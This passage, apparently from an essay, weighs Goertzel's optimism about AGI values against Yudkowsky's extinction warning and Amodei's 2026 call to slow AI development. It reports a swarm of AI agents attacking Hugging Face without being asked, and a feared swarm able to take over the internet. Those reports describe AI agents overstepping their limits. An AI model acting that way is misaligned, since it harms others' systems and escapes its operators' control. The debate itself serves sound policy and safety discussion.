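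Goertzel complained that his opponents had shown only that disaster was possible, then treated it as likely. This is a fair objection to anyone who is nearly certain of extinction. But someone who intends to build AGI needs some evidence that disaster is unlikely, and a flaw in the opposing argument doesn't provide any.

Goertzel also thought the proof of safety the institute wanted was impossible, because nobody has a precise definition of safety and any proof would rest on today's physics, which may change. His own sketch of a provably safe AGI, called GOLEM, would need far too much computing power. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that a guarantee was unlikely but denied that the only options were to hold AGI back or proceed recklessly.

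In 2010 Goertzel suggested building simple AGIs first and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

### Would a superintelligence be kind?

Yudkowsky has not softened his position. In a 2023 statement quoted in *Skeptic*, he said that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel accused them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but a reader commenting on his reply pointed out that the book's claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Those techniques produce a neural network through training, so nobody specifies its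 goals line by line.

Their fear relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Shapira added that people and machines have to share one world. An AI that is much better than people at achieving its goals may therefore stop them from achieving theirs, even if it isn't hostile to them.

Goertzel grants that a brilliant mind with a terrible goal could exist, but he calls this thesis misleading because he thinks such minds are improbable in practice. In his view, a mind's values grow together with the rest of it. He notes that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and that people extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. However, mammals also have to care for their young, which could explain their compassion equally well.

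He also points out that companies can use training to influence how language models behave. That is encouraging, but it counts against his broader claim, because if training can give a capable model good values, it can presumably also give an equally capable model bad ones.

Goertzel compares making an AGI kind to raising a child, who needs both an inborn capacity for compassion and a loving upbringing. He thinks this is no harder than other major feats of engineering, as long as the builders care more about human benefit than about profit or national security.

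The child could also rewrite its own brain. Suppose an AGI's values start slightly off, and each rewrite corrects a tenth of the remaining error. After fifty rewrites, about half a per cent of the original error is left. If each rewrite instead increases the error by a tenth, the error grows to about 117 times its original size.

Goertzel has a mathematical argument that a well-designed, already compassionate AGI would probably stay compassionate, but only if it has enough intelligence and computing power to simulate a change before making it. He told Shapira that he could not prove this for a machine barely as intelligent as a person, and he considers the period when AGI is at that level the most dangerous. He also could not convince himself that an AGI that starts out nasty would become kind.

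A reader's comment on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* suggests that nobody knows which goals go with very great intelligence, so nobody has reason to expect it to lead towards human values or away from them. This more modest position undermines both Goertzel's optimism and Yudkowsky's near certainty, but it still leaves plenty of reason for caution.

### The call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares much of Goertzel's impatience, but on 12 September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

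He had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading company, then having democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and finally seeking a global agreement. He did not want companies to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

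The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported him, but others wanted more. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for the United States and China to adopt a verified slowdown, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its safety standards are woefully inadequate.

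Two days after Amodei's essay, Goertzel (2026) conceded in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that much of the new alarm was reasonable and that developers were not taking enough care. But he saw sincere worry mixed with "crass self-interest" and elitism. He thought people routinely deceive themselves about their motives, and he admitted to his own bouts of grandiosity. He concluded that there is no group of good people to whom the world can safely entrust AGI.

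That is a good argument for sharing control, though it also applies to Goertzel's hope that his own group will build AGI first. Amodei's claim that another year of research would make AI safer could still be true, whatever his motives are.

Goertzel's practical objection is stronger. In June, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Goertzel replied that inspectors can check a pause only while AI needs enormous data centres, and that poorer countries would be giving up a technology that was making them richer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's slowdown, so Goertzel's doubts about enforcement look justified.

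However, the leading systems still need those data centres. If Hyperon worked as Goertzel hopes, it would remove the means of enforcing a pause, including the one that in 2010 he thought humanity might choose.

Amodei's plan also resembles Goertzel's own from 2010. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's models can teach them a great deal. Goertzel could answer that language models are the wrong systems to study because they will not become AGI. But if so, slowing the companies that build them would delay AGI only a little and would give his own group a better chance of building it first.

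### Why a short timeline makes both sides more urgent

Goertzel expects AGI in 2029. If he is right, a year's delay could decide whether a sick person lives to receive a cure, and an open project would have only about three years to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling the first AGI. If AGI were eighty years away, nobody would need to hurry. His grandmother would die before it arrived regardless, and researchers would have decades to work on safety.

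The same date makes Amodei want to slow down. Laws take time to pass, so he wants companies to set standards together before legislators act. Extra research time is also more useful when researchers can already study models that resemble the dangerous ones.

A short timeline makes both plans harder to carry out. Goertzel points out that arms-control treaties took decades to build, and that Anthropic admits there isn't that much time. His own plan is also short of time, because by about 2029 his network would need a form of government that nobody has yet shown to work. He also worries about countries too poor to pay a basic income to people who lose their jobs to AI, such as the Central African Republic. If someone turned Shapira's dial today, Goertzel would have about eighteen months to solve these problems.
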